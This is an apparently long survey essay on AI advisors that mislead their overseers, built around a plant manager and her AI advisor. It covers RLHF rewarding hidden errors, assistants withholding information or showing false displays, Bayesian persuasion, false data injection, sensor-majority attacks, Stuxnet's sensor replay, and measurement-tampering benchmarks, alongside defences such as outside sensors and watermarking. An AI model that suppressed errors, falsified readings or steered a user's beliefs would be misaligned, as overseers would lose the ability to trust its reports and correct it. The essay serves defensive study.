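Knowing the agent's behaviour would help more. If the rater knows exactly how the agent acts in every situation and reasons perfectly, a behaviour's average G_obs equals its average G. She could then rate the behaviour correctly without observing anything, by calculating what it achieves on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. A rater's beliefs may be accurate when training starts, but training changes the agent. For example, silence might mean success 80% of the time at first, but less often once the assistant learns to hide its failures.

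Developers could instead correct for what raters can't see. If they knew what the user believes after each observation, they could work backwards from her preferences to G. In four small simulated cases where standard RLHF failed, this correction found the best behaviour in three, one of them by luck. It failed in the other because a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the ratings determine only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward model could fit every rating and still assign a high value to success with errors suppressed, which would encourage the assistant to hide errors. The correction also requires a model of each rater's beliefs, which differ from person to person.

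Some of the assumptions are plainly false of real people, who don't assign a probability to every possible history of a computer system and average over them. Lang and colleagues argue that this makes their model optimistic, since real raters should do no better. A more important limit for the plant is that their analysis assumes that what the user sees depends only on the state of the environment. This leaves out the case where the AI itself tells her what happened. Their example is a system that manages someone's assets and assures the owner that they are growing when they aren't. The manager's evening summary at the plant is also the AI's own account, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it.

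### An assistant with the user's own goals

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar terminal at which the best assistant reveals its errors. CUDA installs correctly half the time, and logging is off by default. The user then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth +1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it averages −0.5, so she should do nothing and get 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she can run the experiment only when CUDA works, for an average of 0.5. The assistant turns logging on because its reward depends on the result she actually gets, not on her impression of its work.

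In this model, called an assistance game, the human and the assistant always receive the same reward. Only the human knows her preferences at the start, and each may see things the other cannot. Emmons and colleagues find three situations in which the assistant reduces what the human sees despite their shared reward.

In one definition, an action is observation interference if some other action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would give the human strictly more information. One observation gives strictly more information than another if a person who doesn't know the true state could produce the second from the first by deleting or scrambling parts of it, but couldn't produce the first from the second. Switching off camera 7 is interference if it changes only what the human sees. It is not interference if it saves power that a pump needs, because the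 choice then also affects the plant.

An assistant may interfere because it knows something the user doesn't. Suppose a user asks for a list of available CUDA versions and picks one. The assistant can see which versions work with her other software, but it can influence her only by deleting entries from the list. If six versions are available and only two work, a random pick succeeds one time in three. If the assistant deletes the four that don't work, every pick succeeds. The deletions leave her better off, but they are still interference because the shorter list gives her less information about what is available.

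This incentive disappears if the assistant has no private information. It also disappears if the assistant can send her messages of any length without either of them spending time or effort, since it could then tell her which versions work. Emmons and colleagues doubt real messages meet this condition, because reading takes time and people and software misunderstand each other.

Whether deleting entries counts as interference also depends on what the user knows about the assistant's policy, the rule for what it does in every situation. If she knows that it deletes exactly the incompatible versions, she can tell from the short list, but not from the full one, which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition that compares whole policies instead of single actions. They prove that the user and the assistant always have a best pair of policies in which the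 assistant's policy doesn't interfere under this definition.

An assistant may also interfere with what a user sees to learn what she wants. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers on a shared cluster. She cares a lot about whether a machine uses graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the brand of processor. Both machines have ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only which brand she prefers. If the assistant makes one of them falsely appear to be a graphics machine, her choice shows which type she prefers. The assistant later has to pick a machine for her, which is worth 10 if it is the type she prefers and 0 otherwise. Her own choice now is worth at most 1. If she is equally likely to prefer either type, an assistant that doesn't interfere averages at most 1 + 5 = 6, and one that does gets at least 10.

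The false display is unnecessary if the user and the assistant have agreed on a code, for example that she picks the first machine whenever she prefers graphics chips, whatever is on offer. Emmons and colleagues consider such a code implausible. The display is also unnecessary if the two can communicate freely, because she could state her preference. Emmons and colleagues have in mind an assistant with so many decisions to make that asking about each would be a nuisance. That seems a weak justification for a false display, since the assistant would need to ask only once about a preference that covers many decisions.

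The remaining reason for an assistant to withhold information is that users make mistakes. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The better setting is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. The full manual gives the value of each setting, while a short summary only identifies the better one. Her choices follow the Boltzmann formula, a standard model in which people usually pick the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. With the manual, she picks the wrong setting 27% of the time when the difference is 1, and almost never when it is 7. With the summary, she knows only that the better setting is worth 4 on average, so she picks the wrong one about 2% of the time. Her average reward is 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, so the assistant withholds the manual.

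This incentive disappears if the user always picks the best option, and for very error-prone users the manual is better. The result depends heavily on the formula used to model the user's choices. In that formula, the manual leads to extra mistakes only because a user who learns that little is at stake chooses more carelessly. Emmons and colleagues partly attribute the result to a long manual being easier to misread, but the formula doesn't include length.

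They also simulated a shopping game with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two scores. The user sees one score for every product, and the assistant sees the other score for some of them. When the assistant had no scores of its own, each product it hid lowered the average payoff. The more scores it had, the more products it could hide to raise the payoff, until hiding removed too much of what the user knew. With a user who chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five products, in effect making the choice for her.

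A user's beliefs can stay calibrated with any of these assistants, meaning that the things she considers 30% likely turn out to be true 30% of the time. If she knows the assistant's policy and how the environment works, she can account for the assistant's effect on what she sees. For example, a manager who knows that her advisor shows a normal display whether or not there is a leak will ignore the display. She is less well informed than she would be with an honest display, but her estimate of the risk is correct. For this reason, Emmons and colleagues use the word "interference" instead of "deception".

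To know an assistant's policy, a user must know what it would do in every situation, including ones that have never come up. Nobody can find this out by inspecting a large neural network, and the policy changes whenever developers retrain the network. Emmons and colleagues prove that the user stays calibrated after retraining if she knows the original policy and the rule for updating it. She also stays calibrated if she is unsure of the policy, as long as the probabilities she gives to the possible policies are calibrated. But she would need a source for those probabilities, such as a record of how similar systems behaved, checked by someone who didn't depend on those systems.

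Another objection is that these results describe ideal players. Finding the best pair of policies is computationally intractable in general, so a trained assistant might interfere where an ideal one would not, or fail to interfere where an ideal one would.

### A user who knows the rule

Knowing the system's full policy does not protect a user whose goals differ from the system's. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to carry out and must report its full result. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

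The same numbers apply to the plant. Suppose the manager decides every morning whether to restart a unit, and the unit is safe on 30% of mornings. She restarts it if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be safe. The advisor's goal is a restart every morning. The advisor runs a test that shows a green or red light, and the manager knows how the test works.

With no test she would never restart, because 30% is below her threshold. A perfect test would lead her to restart on 30% of mornings. The advisor can do better with a test that always shows green when the unit is safe and also shows green in 3 of every 7 unsafe cases. Over 100 mornings:

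| | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Safe (30 mornings) | 30 | 0 |
| Unsafe (70 mornings) | 30 | 40 |

When she sees green, the unit is safe in 30 cases out of 60, which just meets her threshold, so she restarts on 60% of mornings. She makes no error, and the advisor never fakes a result. The advisor might have set a leak test's sensitivity low enough to miss three-sevenths of the dangerous leaks.

Bayes' rule limits how much the advisor can influence the manager. Her beliefs after the test must average out to the belief she started with. In this case, she puts the chance of safety at 50% when the test shows green, which happens 60% of the time, and at 0% the other 40% of the time, for an average of 30%. If the test showed green in 4 of every 7 unsafe cases, a green light would mean only a 43% chance of safety, and she would never restart. Under the best rule, a green light brings her belief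 exactly to her threshold, and a red light makes her certain of danger.

The highest approval rate the advisor can get equals the manager's starting belief that the unit is safe divided by her threshold for restarting it, as long as the threshold is higher than that belief. Few managers would restart a chemical unit on even odds. If she requires 90%, the rate falls to 0.3/0.9, or 33%, slightly above the 30% a perfect test would give. If she already thought the unit was probably safe and kept the 50% threshold, she would restart it by default, and an advisor that wanted restarts would do best to tell her nothing.

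At the 50% threshold, the test doesn't make her right more often. If she never restarted, she would be right on 70 mornings out of 100. With the test, she is right on the 30 safe mornings and the 40 red ones, which is also 70.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, extend this to an AI system that reports on many yes-or-no facts at once. The user gets a point for each correct guess, and the system gets a point for each guess of "yes". If the facts are independent and the system chooses its signals optimally, the user's expected score is the same as it would be without the system. If the facts are related, a signal about one can reveal something about another, so her score may rise. Yachbes and Tardos prove that it can never rise by more than half, and they give an example with six facts in which it rises by about 26%.

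The assumption that people question most is commitment, which requires the advisor to fix its rule before it learns whether the unit is safe and to follow that rule afterwards. When the rule calls for red, the advisor would prefer to show green. If nothing prevents that, it shows green every morning, and a manager who understands this ignores the light and never restarts the unit.

Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption for particular institutions. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and researchers must register a clinical trial before it begins if they want a major medical journal to consider it. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, adds that a school can commit through a publicly known grading policy. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender who can commit always does at least as well as one who can't. In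 the plant, an advisor whose user understands its strategy can therefore get a restart on at most 60% of mornings. If the manager takes green at face value, an advisor can get a restart every morning by always showing her green.

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, object that AI advisors speak after seeing the facts and cannot commit to a verified rule for what they will say. They prefer an older model, called cheap talk, in which nobody can check the messages and sending one does not itself affect anyone's payoff. It predicts that a biased advisor will reveal only which broad range the truth falls in, and will use fewer ranges as its bias grows. They tested eight language models as advisors. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1 and got its highest payoff if the user's estimate was too high by a fixed amount.

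The models revealed far more than the theory predicts. At the largest bias, the theory allows messages with a score of 0.18 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full information). The models' messages scored 0.82 on average, leaving out one model that often broke the required format. They mostly reported the true number plus the bias, so a user who knows the bias can subtract it. Instructions to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. But when the prompt gave the number of ranges that the theory predicts, the newer reasoning models stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, so they could be strategically vague. Hasani Balyani and colleagues show that describing a payoff in a prompt didn't lead the models to use this ability. A model trained with rewards for approvals might behave differently.

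Users may also not know the rule. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), the user estimates it over repeated rounds and learns the true state after each one. Her estimation errors can hurt the sender more when her beliefs are close to her threshold, and in the plant example a green light puts her belief exactly at the threshold. If she slightly overestimates how often the light is green on unsafe mornings, she stops restarting the unit. A cautious advisor would leave a margin, for example by showing green in only 2 of every 7 unsafe cases. A green light would then mean a 60% chance of safety, and she would restart on half of all mornings. But she can learn the rule only if she later finds out whether the unit was safe, and she may depend on the advisor for that information too.

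*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) has the persuading model explain its rule to the user during the conversation, but the user still has to trust that the model follows it.

The sender may lack knowledge as well. To work out the figure of 3 in 7, the advisor needs to know how often the unit is safe. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know how common guilt is. In a LessWrong forum discussion also titled *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist new to AI alignment suggests applying the model to persuasive AI. A doubt raised there is whether anyone could list all the relevant states of the world in most practical cases. This is less of a problem for a single question with two answers, such as whether a unit is safe, than for an assistant that talks about any subject.

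### Mistaken users and conflicting goals

The models differ in what they require of the user and of the system:

| Why the system gains | Must the user hold false beliefs? | Must goals conflict? | What removes the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better ratings (Lang and colleagues) | Yes | Not at first, but training on ratings creates a conflict | Raters who see everything, or who know the policy and reason perfectly |
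| Passing on private information (Emmons and colleagues) | No | No | Free messages to the user |
| Learning her preferences (Emmons and colleagues) | No | No | Free messages both ways, or an agreed code |
| Preventing her errors (Emmons and colleagues) | No, but she must sometimes choose badly | No | A user who always picks the best option |
| Winning approval (Kamenica and Gentzkow) | No | Yes | Shared goals, or a test the user designs |

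The false display of a graphics machine can reveal a user's preference even if she knows that some displays are false. The machine that looks right for graphics is still more likely to be the right one, so her choice still shows which kind she wants.

These differences affect what the plant's owners should do. If the advisor's reports are too optimistic because its raters misjudged what silence meant, the owners can show the raters the full logs or teach them how the advisor behaves. Neither would help the manager with the green light, who already knows the rule. She would have to choose the test herself, demand stronger evidence before restarting, or find an advisor that doesn't gain from restarts.

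One system could have both problems. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues that RLHF turns a model's text into a persuasion signal, because training selects the text that earns the highest reward, and reward goes up when users believe the model did as they asked. The comparison holds in one respect, because a trained model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so its way of responding is settled before it sees any particular case, much like the prosecutor's choice of investigation. But unlike the judge, who knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, users don't know what rule training has produced, so the limit that Bayes' rule places on the advisor no longer protects them.

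A user who notices that something is missing from her screen can't infer a bad motive from that alone, since an assistant that shares her goals might also have removed it. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. This would help the user whatever the assistant's reasons, provided that the assistant can't alter the disclosure or the unedited view before they reach her.

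## Mathematical limits on checking a recording or a set of sensors

An unedited view helps the manager only if she can tell that it is unedited. Simple mathematics limits how well she can tell this from the recording alone, and how much adding sensors helps.

### What one recording is worth

Suppose a contractor sends her a phone video of a worker opening the wrong valve. Before she watched it, she put the chance that he had done so at 10%. How far the video should change her mind depends on its likelihood ratio. This is the chance that she would get such a video if the worker opened the valve, divided by the chance that she would get it if he didn't. Bayes' rule then takes a short form:

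odds after the video = odds before the video × likelihood ratio

A 10% chance that the worker made the mistake is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose that if the worker did make it, someone would film it and send her the video 90% of the time. If a convincing fake takes a studio and a week of work, she might get a false video of this kind one time in a thousand when the worker made no mistake. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 0.9/0.001, or 900. Multiplying the odds by 900 gives 100 to 1, so she should be 99% sure that the worker made the mistake. If anyone on the site can make the video on a phone in a minute, she might get a false one 30% of the time. The ratio falls to 3 and the odds become 1 to 3, so she should be only 25% sure.

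She can't see whether this particular video is genuine, so the calculation is the same either way. When videos are easy to fake, genuine ones therefore become weaker evidence too. The philosopher Don Fallis makes this argument in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), which concludes that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. *Real Fakes* discusses his account and distinguishes harm to belief from harm to knowledge. A manager who still trusts genuine videos as she always did will be right about the valve, but she may no longer have good enough grounds to know it.

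In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) argues that such worries are overdone, because social norms govern how people make and use recordings and people have long manipulated photographs. The ratio depends on how often somebody would pass off a fake as real, which depends only partly on the cost of making one. If the contractor would lose his licence for faking a video, the chance of a false one might stay at 1% even with free software. The ratio would then be 90, and she should be 91% sure. Such norms work best on people who have a licence or a reputation to lose. It is less clear what would restrain an AI advisor whose training rewarded reassuring pictures.

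More recordings help if they come from people who aren't working together, because the recordings' ratios then multiply. If each video has a ratio of 3, a second one takes the manager from 25% to 50% and a third takes her to 75%. If the contractor made all three, she should stay close to 25%.

### What software can find in the file

A detector might raise the ratio by picking out signs of fabrication that she can't see. How well any detector can do depends on how much fakes differ from real recordings, which can be measured by the total variation distance, or TV. For any yes-or-no feature of a clip, such as whether all the shadows point the same way, there is a gap between the share of fakes that have it and the share of real clips that have it. TV is the largest such gap for any feature, however complicated. It is 0 if fakes and real clips have exactly the same statistics, and 1 if some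 feature separates them perfectly.

"The detector flags this clip" is itself a yes-or-no feature. The share of fakes that a detector flags can therefore exceed the share of real clips that it flags by at most TV. With equal numbers of fake and real clips, its accuracy is the average of the share of fakes it flags and the share of real clips it passes, so

accuracy ≤ (1 + TV)/2

With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2 between real and fake clips, no detector can be right more than 60% of the time. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) uses Le Cam's lemma to state the same limit for generated images. The lemma shows that the rate of missed fakes and the rate of false alarms add up to at least 1 − TV. At a TV of 0.2, a detector that never flags a real clip as fake must miss at least 80% of the fakes.

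The limit became well known through work on text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves that no detector's AUROC can exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance between human and machine text. When TV is 0.2, the maximum is 68%. An AUROC above 90% requires a TV of more than 0.5. A university could catch 90% of machine-written essays while accusing fewer than 1% of honest students only if TV were more than 0.89. In the paper's experiments, the estimated TV fell as language models got better.

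*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) accepts the limit but objects that people often have more than one sample to judge. Suppose a faint flaw occurs in 60% of fake clips and 40% of real ones, and nothing else separates them. From one clip, a detector is right 60% of the time. If an account posts only fakes or only real clips, a detector that checks whether most of the clips have the flaw is right about 85% of the time with 25 clips and 98% of the time with 101. This works because the total variation distance (TV) between a collection of real clips and a collection of fakes approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. But the samples have to be independent, and successive frames of one video are not. They also have to be all real or all fake, so someone who needs only one false clip can hide it among a hundred real ones.

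The formula doesn't give the value of TV for today's videos, so only tests can show how well detectors work now. Makers of fakes can train on the same public videos that analysts learn from, so *Noise-Coded Illumination* (Michael, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes judging videos only by whether they look natural as a losing strategy in the long run. The paper points out that an analyst does better with facts about the particular scene. If she knows that it was raining, or that the worker was in another city, she can reject a clip that looks perfectly natural.

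A system that controls the recordings can replay old footage, which is easier than generating fake footage. Last Tuesday's footage of the tank came from the real camera, so its pictures have the same statistics as other real pictures. For a detector that examines only the pictures, the total variation distance (TV) is therefore 0, and accuracy is limited to 50%.

### Base rates and chosen clips

In the earlier example, a detector that flags 90% of fakes and 10% of real clips was nearly always wrong when it raised an alarm, because only one clip in a thousand was fake. If 1% of 10,000 clips are fake, it flags 90 fakes and 990 real clips, so about 8% of its alarms are correct. If half the clips are fake, 90% of its alarms are correct.

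The manager cannot safely ignore most alarms, because the 1% is an average over all clips, most of which nobody had any reason to fake. An adversary will choose to fake the clips that matter. Footage from camera 7 on the night of a leak might be far more likely to be fake than footage of the car park.

The adversary can also run the detector first and show her only fakes that pass. All 990 flagged clips are then real, and all 100 fakes are among the 9,010 cleared clips. A cleared clip now has a 1.1% chance of being fake, slightly more than before she ran the detector. If each new version of a fake has an independent 10% chance of passing, the adversary needs ten attempts on average to get one that passes. The developers measured the 90% detection rate on fakes that nobody had selected to beat the detector.

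### Readings that agree with one another

The manager could check whether her instruments' readings are consistent with each other, instead of examining single recordings. Suppose two metered pipes feed one main. Pipe A carries 40 litres a minute, pipe B carries 60, and the meter on the main reads 100. If someone raises A's reading to 50, the pipe readings add up to 110 while the main still reads 100, and the software raises an alarm. If they also raise the main's reading to 110, the totals match and the software raises no alarm.

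A person who controls any two of the three meters can do this. If they control the meters on A and B, they can add 10 to one reading and subtract 10 from the other. The third meter is still accurate, but it doesn't help detect the change.

Power grids have the same weakness on a much larger scale. Grid operators can't measure everything directly, so software estimates the state of the grid from many meter readings and a model of how they relate. It also looks for bad readings that don't fit the model. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can get past this check. In the linear version of the model, the readings are

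z = Hx + e

where x is the state of the grid, e is measurement error, and the matrix H describes what each meter would read in each state. The software finds the state x̂ that fits best, and examines the leftover z − Hx̂. An attacker chooses any false change c to the state and adds Hc to the readings. The best fit moves to x̂ + c, and the leftover is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The mismatch between the readings and the system's estimate is exactly what it was before the attack, however large the false change, so a stricter alarm threshold won't detect the attack. In the pipe example, c is 10 extra litres in pipe A, and Hc adds 10 to the readings for A and the main.

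The attacker must know the grid's configuration and have access to the right meters. Operators can block the attack by protecting enough meters that those readings alone determine the whole state. For the pipes, this takes two meters because there are two unknown flows. An advisor that handles every reading has both the knowledge and the access from its ordinary work.

### When a majority of sensors is false

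Detecting that something is wrong is easier than finding out what is true. Suppose the flows in two pipes should add up to the flow in a third, and the meters read 50, 60 and 100. One of the meters may be wrong, but the manager can't tell which. The true flows could be 40, 60 and 100, or 50, 50 and 100, or 50, 60 and 110.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many of a system's sensors an attacker can control before the defender can no longer be sure of recovering the system's true state. They assume that the system changes over time according to linear equations, which the defender knows exactly. They also assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout and can make them report anything, and that the defender doesn't know which sensors these are. Under these assumptions, nobody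 can guarantee recovery once the attacker controls half or more of the sensors.

An attacker who controls at least half of the sensors measuring the same quantity can make its true value impossible to recover from the readings. Suppose a tank at 80 degrees has five thermometers. If an attacker sets two of them to 60, a manager who knows that at most two are false can conclude that the tank is at 80. If the attacker sets three to 60, the readings are 80, 80, 60, 60 and 60. She would see the same readings if the tank were at 60 and an attacker had set two thermometers to 80, so no software could choose correctly in both cases. With four thermometers, an attacker needs to control only two to prevent recovery.

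Some systems tolerate fewer false sensors than the best case of just under half. Correcting q false sensors requires any two different states to produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. In the pipe example, an extra 10 litres in pipe A changes only two readings, so the manager can't correct even one false meter. Watching a process over time can help, because the physics links later readings to earlier ones. Fawzi and colleagues prove that in almost all linear systems, the number of false sensors that can be corrected reaches the maximum, which is the largest whole number below half the number of sensors. This takes at most as many time steps as the state has variables, and watching for longer doesn't increase the number.

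Even when recovery is possible, it may take a lot of computation. The best method searches for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the data. This problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster approximation that succeeds under stricter conditions.

*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) presents two methods that, under additional conditions, recover the state even when more than half of the sensors are false. The earlier limit still holds, because it applies to a guarantee for every state and every attack. The additional conditions have to exclude cases like the three false thermometers, where two temperatures fit the data equally well.

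The manager's advisor is a harder case than any of these. Fawzi and colleagues count a sensor as attacked if someone alters its data on the way to the receiver. If all twelve cameras and every gauge report through the advisor, and the advisor falsifies what it passes on, all of her sensors count as attacked at once.

### What operators at Natanz could see

Stuxnet put its attackers in this position. The early version replayed 21 seconds of sensor values, so it mattered when those values were recorded. Values from a quiet period are least likely to look odd when replayed. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec describe how the code first waited for the plant to settle, which could take about 30 days. It started recording only after certain valves had stayed unchanged for 300 successive snapshots, among other conditions.

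During the attack, the code closed valves on most of the centrifuges in the groups it had selected while uranium gas kept flowing in, so the pressure would rise. The stored values would have reached the operators' screens and any alarm software that took its data from the controller. They were consistent with one another because they had all been true at the same moment.

The attackers had to deal separately with the small pressure controllers, one for each stage of the process, which read their own sensors and could open a valve to release excess gas. Langner thinks, though he is not certain, that the code altered the calibration of these sensors so that the controllers would treat any pressure as normal. If he is right, the attackers corrupted the protective equipment's measurements as well as the operators' display.

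Stuxnet's later and better-known attack, which changed the speed of the centrifuges, did not replay a recording, though many accounts say it did. It sped the rotors up from their normal 63,000 revolutions a minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes, and about a month later slowed them to 120 and sped them up again. Meanwhile it suspended the program that updated the speed values in the controller's memory. A screen that read this memory would have kept showing the last normal speed, which would have looked right because the speed is normally constant. Langner could not establish whether the plant had such a screen.

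The operators still had some evidence from outside the controllers. They could see broken centrifuges, but this model often broke. Grey dots on their monitoring screens marked centrifuges that the protection system had shut off, but Langner notes that these dots were an ordinary sight. The operators could also have heard the later attack, because the noise changes noticeably when more than a hundred machines slow almost to a stop and speed up again, but staff in the centrifuge hall wore protective headsets.

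It is uncertain how much damage the replay concealed. McDonald and colleagues consider it unclear whether the early version succeeded. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, reports that a major problem directly affected at least 11 groups of centrifuges in one part of the plant between November 2009 and late January 2010. By then the attackers had moved on to the version without a replay. Up to 10% of centrifuges could fail each year even in normal operation, which makes it harder to tell how many losses Stuxnet caused.

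### A sensor outside the system

Listening in the centrifuge hall could have helped because the sound didn't pass through the infected controller. The manager can get the same benefit from a gauge that she reads in person or one that reports over a separate line.

Such a check works only if the event affects what the instrument measures and somebody compares the reading with the screen. Whoever controls the other readings must also be unable to alter this one or arrange the scene in front of the instrument. Even then, one outside instrument may not be enough. If the manager puts her own meter on pipe A, the advisor can no longer misstate that flow, but it can still add 10 litres to the readings for both pipe B and the main. She needs a second meter to detect this.

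### Random commands that must show up in the readings

Outside sensors cost money, and some sites are hard to reach. Another approach is to change something at random and see whether the readings respond, since a recording can't contain the effect of a random choice made after it was recorded.

Engineers developed active detection to counter replay attacks on industrial plants. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues explain that passive checks, which only analyse readings as they arrive, can fail against an intelligent adversary. One active method, physical watermarking, adds a small random signal to the commands that control the plant. A separate program has a copy of the signal and checks that the sensor readings show its effects.

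Suppose a random number generator opens or closes a valve slightly every minute, which raises or lowers the flow by 2 litres a minute. Ordinary fluctuations have a standard deviation of 4 litres a minute, so a single reading is weak evidence of whether the flow followed the valve. A program therefore averages how far the flow moved in the direction of the valve over 100 minutes, counting movements the other way as negative. With live readings, the average is about 2, give or take 0.4. With replayed readings from last Tuesday, when the random sequence was different, it is about 0, with a similar spread. A cut-off at 1 would separate the two cases nearly every time.

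The disturbance makes control of the plant worse, because the valve is no longer always in the best position. A stronger signal exposes a replay sooner but disturbs the plant more. In *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014) set out the conditions under which a replay attack can work, and designed signals that give the best chance of detection for a given loss of control performance. They tested the methods in simulations.

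The method assumes that the defender has a good model of how the plant responds, and that the attacker doesn't know the random signal. An attacker who sees the signal and has an equally good model can calculate the readings the sensors should show and send those instead. Stuxnet's code sat between the control program and the valves and could read every command. Its fixed loop would not have matched a random signal, but a more elaborate version could have computed a matching response. The manager's advisor would be in the same position if it operated the valves. The manager would have to generate the signal and compare the results on equipment the advisor couldn't read, and the valve would have to carry out her commands.

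The same condition applies to challenges that people can see. She could ask the night shift to hold a card with a random four-digit number in front of camera 7. An old recording would show the right number only by luck. But if the advisor handles her message and can generate video quickly enough, it can add a card with the right number to the video.

### Codes hidden in the light

Michael and colleagues put the challenge into a room's lighting by making a lamp flicker very slightly in a secret pattern that looks like random noise. Any camera in the room, including a stranger's phone, records the pattern, so someone who wants to protect the scene needs to control the lamps but not the cameras.

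For one point in the picture, the recorded brightness at time t is

y(t) = (l + c(t))r + n(t)

Here l is the lamp's steady brightness, c(t) is the secret flicker, r is the share of the lamp's light that reaches the camera from that point, and n(t) is noise. An analyst who knows the code multiplies the recording by c(t) and averages over time. The steady light and the noise cancel out because they are unrelated to the code, and what remains gives r. Doing this for every point produces a picture of the room as if that lamp were the only light. An object that a forger added later usually shows up black, because it never reflected the flicker. If each lamp has a different code, the analyst gets a separate picture for each lamp, and the shadows must be right in every picture for the recording to pass.

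The code also works as a time stamp. In one test, Michael and colleagues filmed a staged interview and cut in an answer from an earlier sound check, so that the guest appeared to support fake campaign videos. The flicker showed that the guest had given the answer before the interviewer asked the question. If the plant's lamps carried such a code, last Tuesday's footage of the tank would match last Tuesday's part of the code and not tonight's.

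They tested the method in nine real scenes, using computer screens and a modified LED lamp that costs less than $50. At a public event with an audience of more than 100, nobody noticed the flicker. Aligning a video's timing with the code was very reliable, even after heavy compression. Locating a false object was less reliable, especially with strong compression, a lot of movement or a lot of light from other sources. Outdoors, sunlight was too bright to detect the code in most of the picture, so they had to recover it from shaded areas.

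The method assumes that the code is secret and that its light reaches the part of the scene in question. It may be inconclusive in very dark or overexposed areas. Michael and colleagues also tested several attacks in which a forger knows about the method and tries to estimate the code from a genuine video. These attacks tended to leave detectable traces, but a forger who only changes the colour or brightness of existing surfaces is especially hard to catch. At the plant, such a change might be enough to hide a crack in the footage.

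Even with the codes, a forger would have to work out how each lamp would light a false object and where the shadows would fall, which is harder than producing one convincing picture. But an advisor that controls the lamps could film a false scene under the correct flicker. A truck parked in front of the puddle would also pass the check, because it reflects the code like everything else in the yard. Michael and colleagues leave open how to manage access to the codes, but the manager would have to keep the codes from her advisor.

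## Experiments and field records of AI systems that misreport what happened

Secret codes and separate meters are worth using only if an AI advisor might actually falsify what it passes on. Researchers have looked for this behaviour in laboratory experiments and in everyday use. In the laboratory, they know what happened and can count the false reports. Everyday use provides far more material, but someone has to work out afterwards what happened, and sometimes the user is the only witness.

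A false report can come from error, from a habit that training rewarded, or from intent to mislead. To show intent, an investigator needs evidence that the system had the correct information and that the falsehood served some goal, and the report itself rarely contains evidence of either.

### Planted tampering

In 2023 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research built four datasets for testing whether software can spot tampering, described in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Each example pairs a text with several yes-or-no measurements of some outcome. The researchers also recorded the true outcome but kept it from the software under test. They built the discrepancies between measurements and outcomes into the examples themselves, so no AI system did any tampering.

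| Collection | Question | Measurements | Example of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still in the vault after a short program has run? | Shine, hardness and printed description of the contents | The program removes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock and rewrites the other two checks |
| Generated stories | Did the AI in a story reach its profit target? | The bank's website, a call to the bank, the transactions | The AI plans a fake bank website and false transaction records |
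| Text properties | Did a passage meet the last condition on a list? | Whether the rewritten passage has joy, predictions and a film reference | Other conditions on the list add similar features |
| Function correctness | Does a program do what its description asks? | Test results | An "add" function doubles its first number, and the tests try only 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the stories, predicted what an auditor in each one would find, and supplied the "true" outcomes, so those outcomes are GPT-4's own judgements.

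Each collection has a trusted part and an untrusted part. In the trusted part, the measurements always match the truth, as on nights when the plant manager understands everything her advisor did. In the collection of programs, the trusted part contains only functions of four lines or fewer. The untrusted part includes some false passes, which are examples that pass every measurement although the outcome is bad, and the software isn't told which ones they are. The diamond collection has 5,000 trusted training examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are false passes. The score is the AUROC for ranking real successes above false passes.

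The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements, including the false ones. To predict them well, the model may have to track where the diamond is, just as the vault's predictor has to account for the screen. They then tried to extract that information with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. A probe trained only on trusted examples can learn to detect whether every measurement looks good instead of whether the diamond is there, because the two coincide in all of those examples.

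The most promising way around this used failed tampering, which leaves measurements in conflict. If camera 7 shows a dry floor while the gauge shows falling pressure, people can tell something is wrong without knowing what. The researchers trained a probe to tell cases with conflicting measurements from trusted ones, then used it to rate cases where the measurements agreed. They trained a second probe to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, guessing that false passes would look least like trusted successes. Another method first removed the part of the model's internal activity that indicates that every measurement looks good, so that the probe had to rely on other information. The last method retrained the model itself, leaving out the combined result for some untrusted examples.

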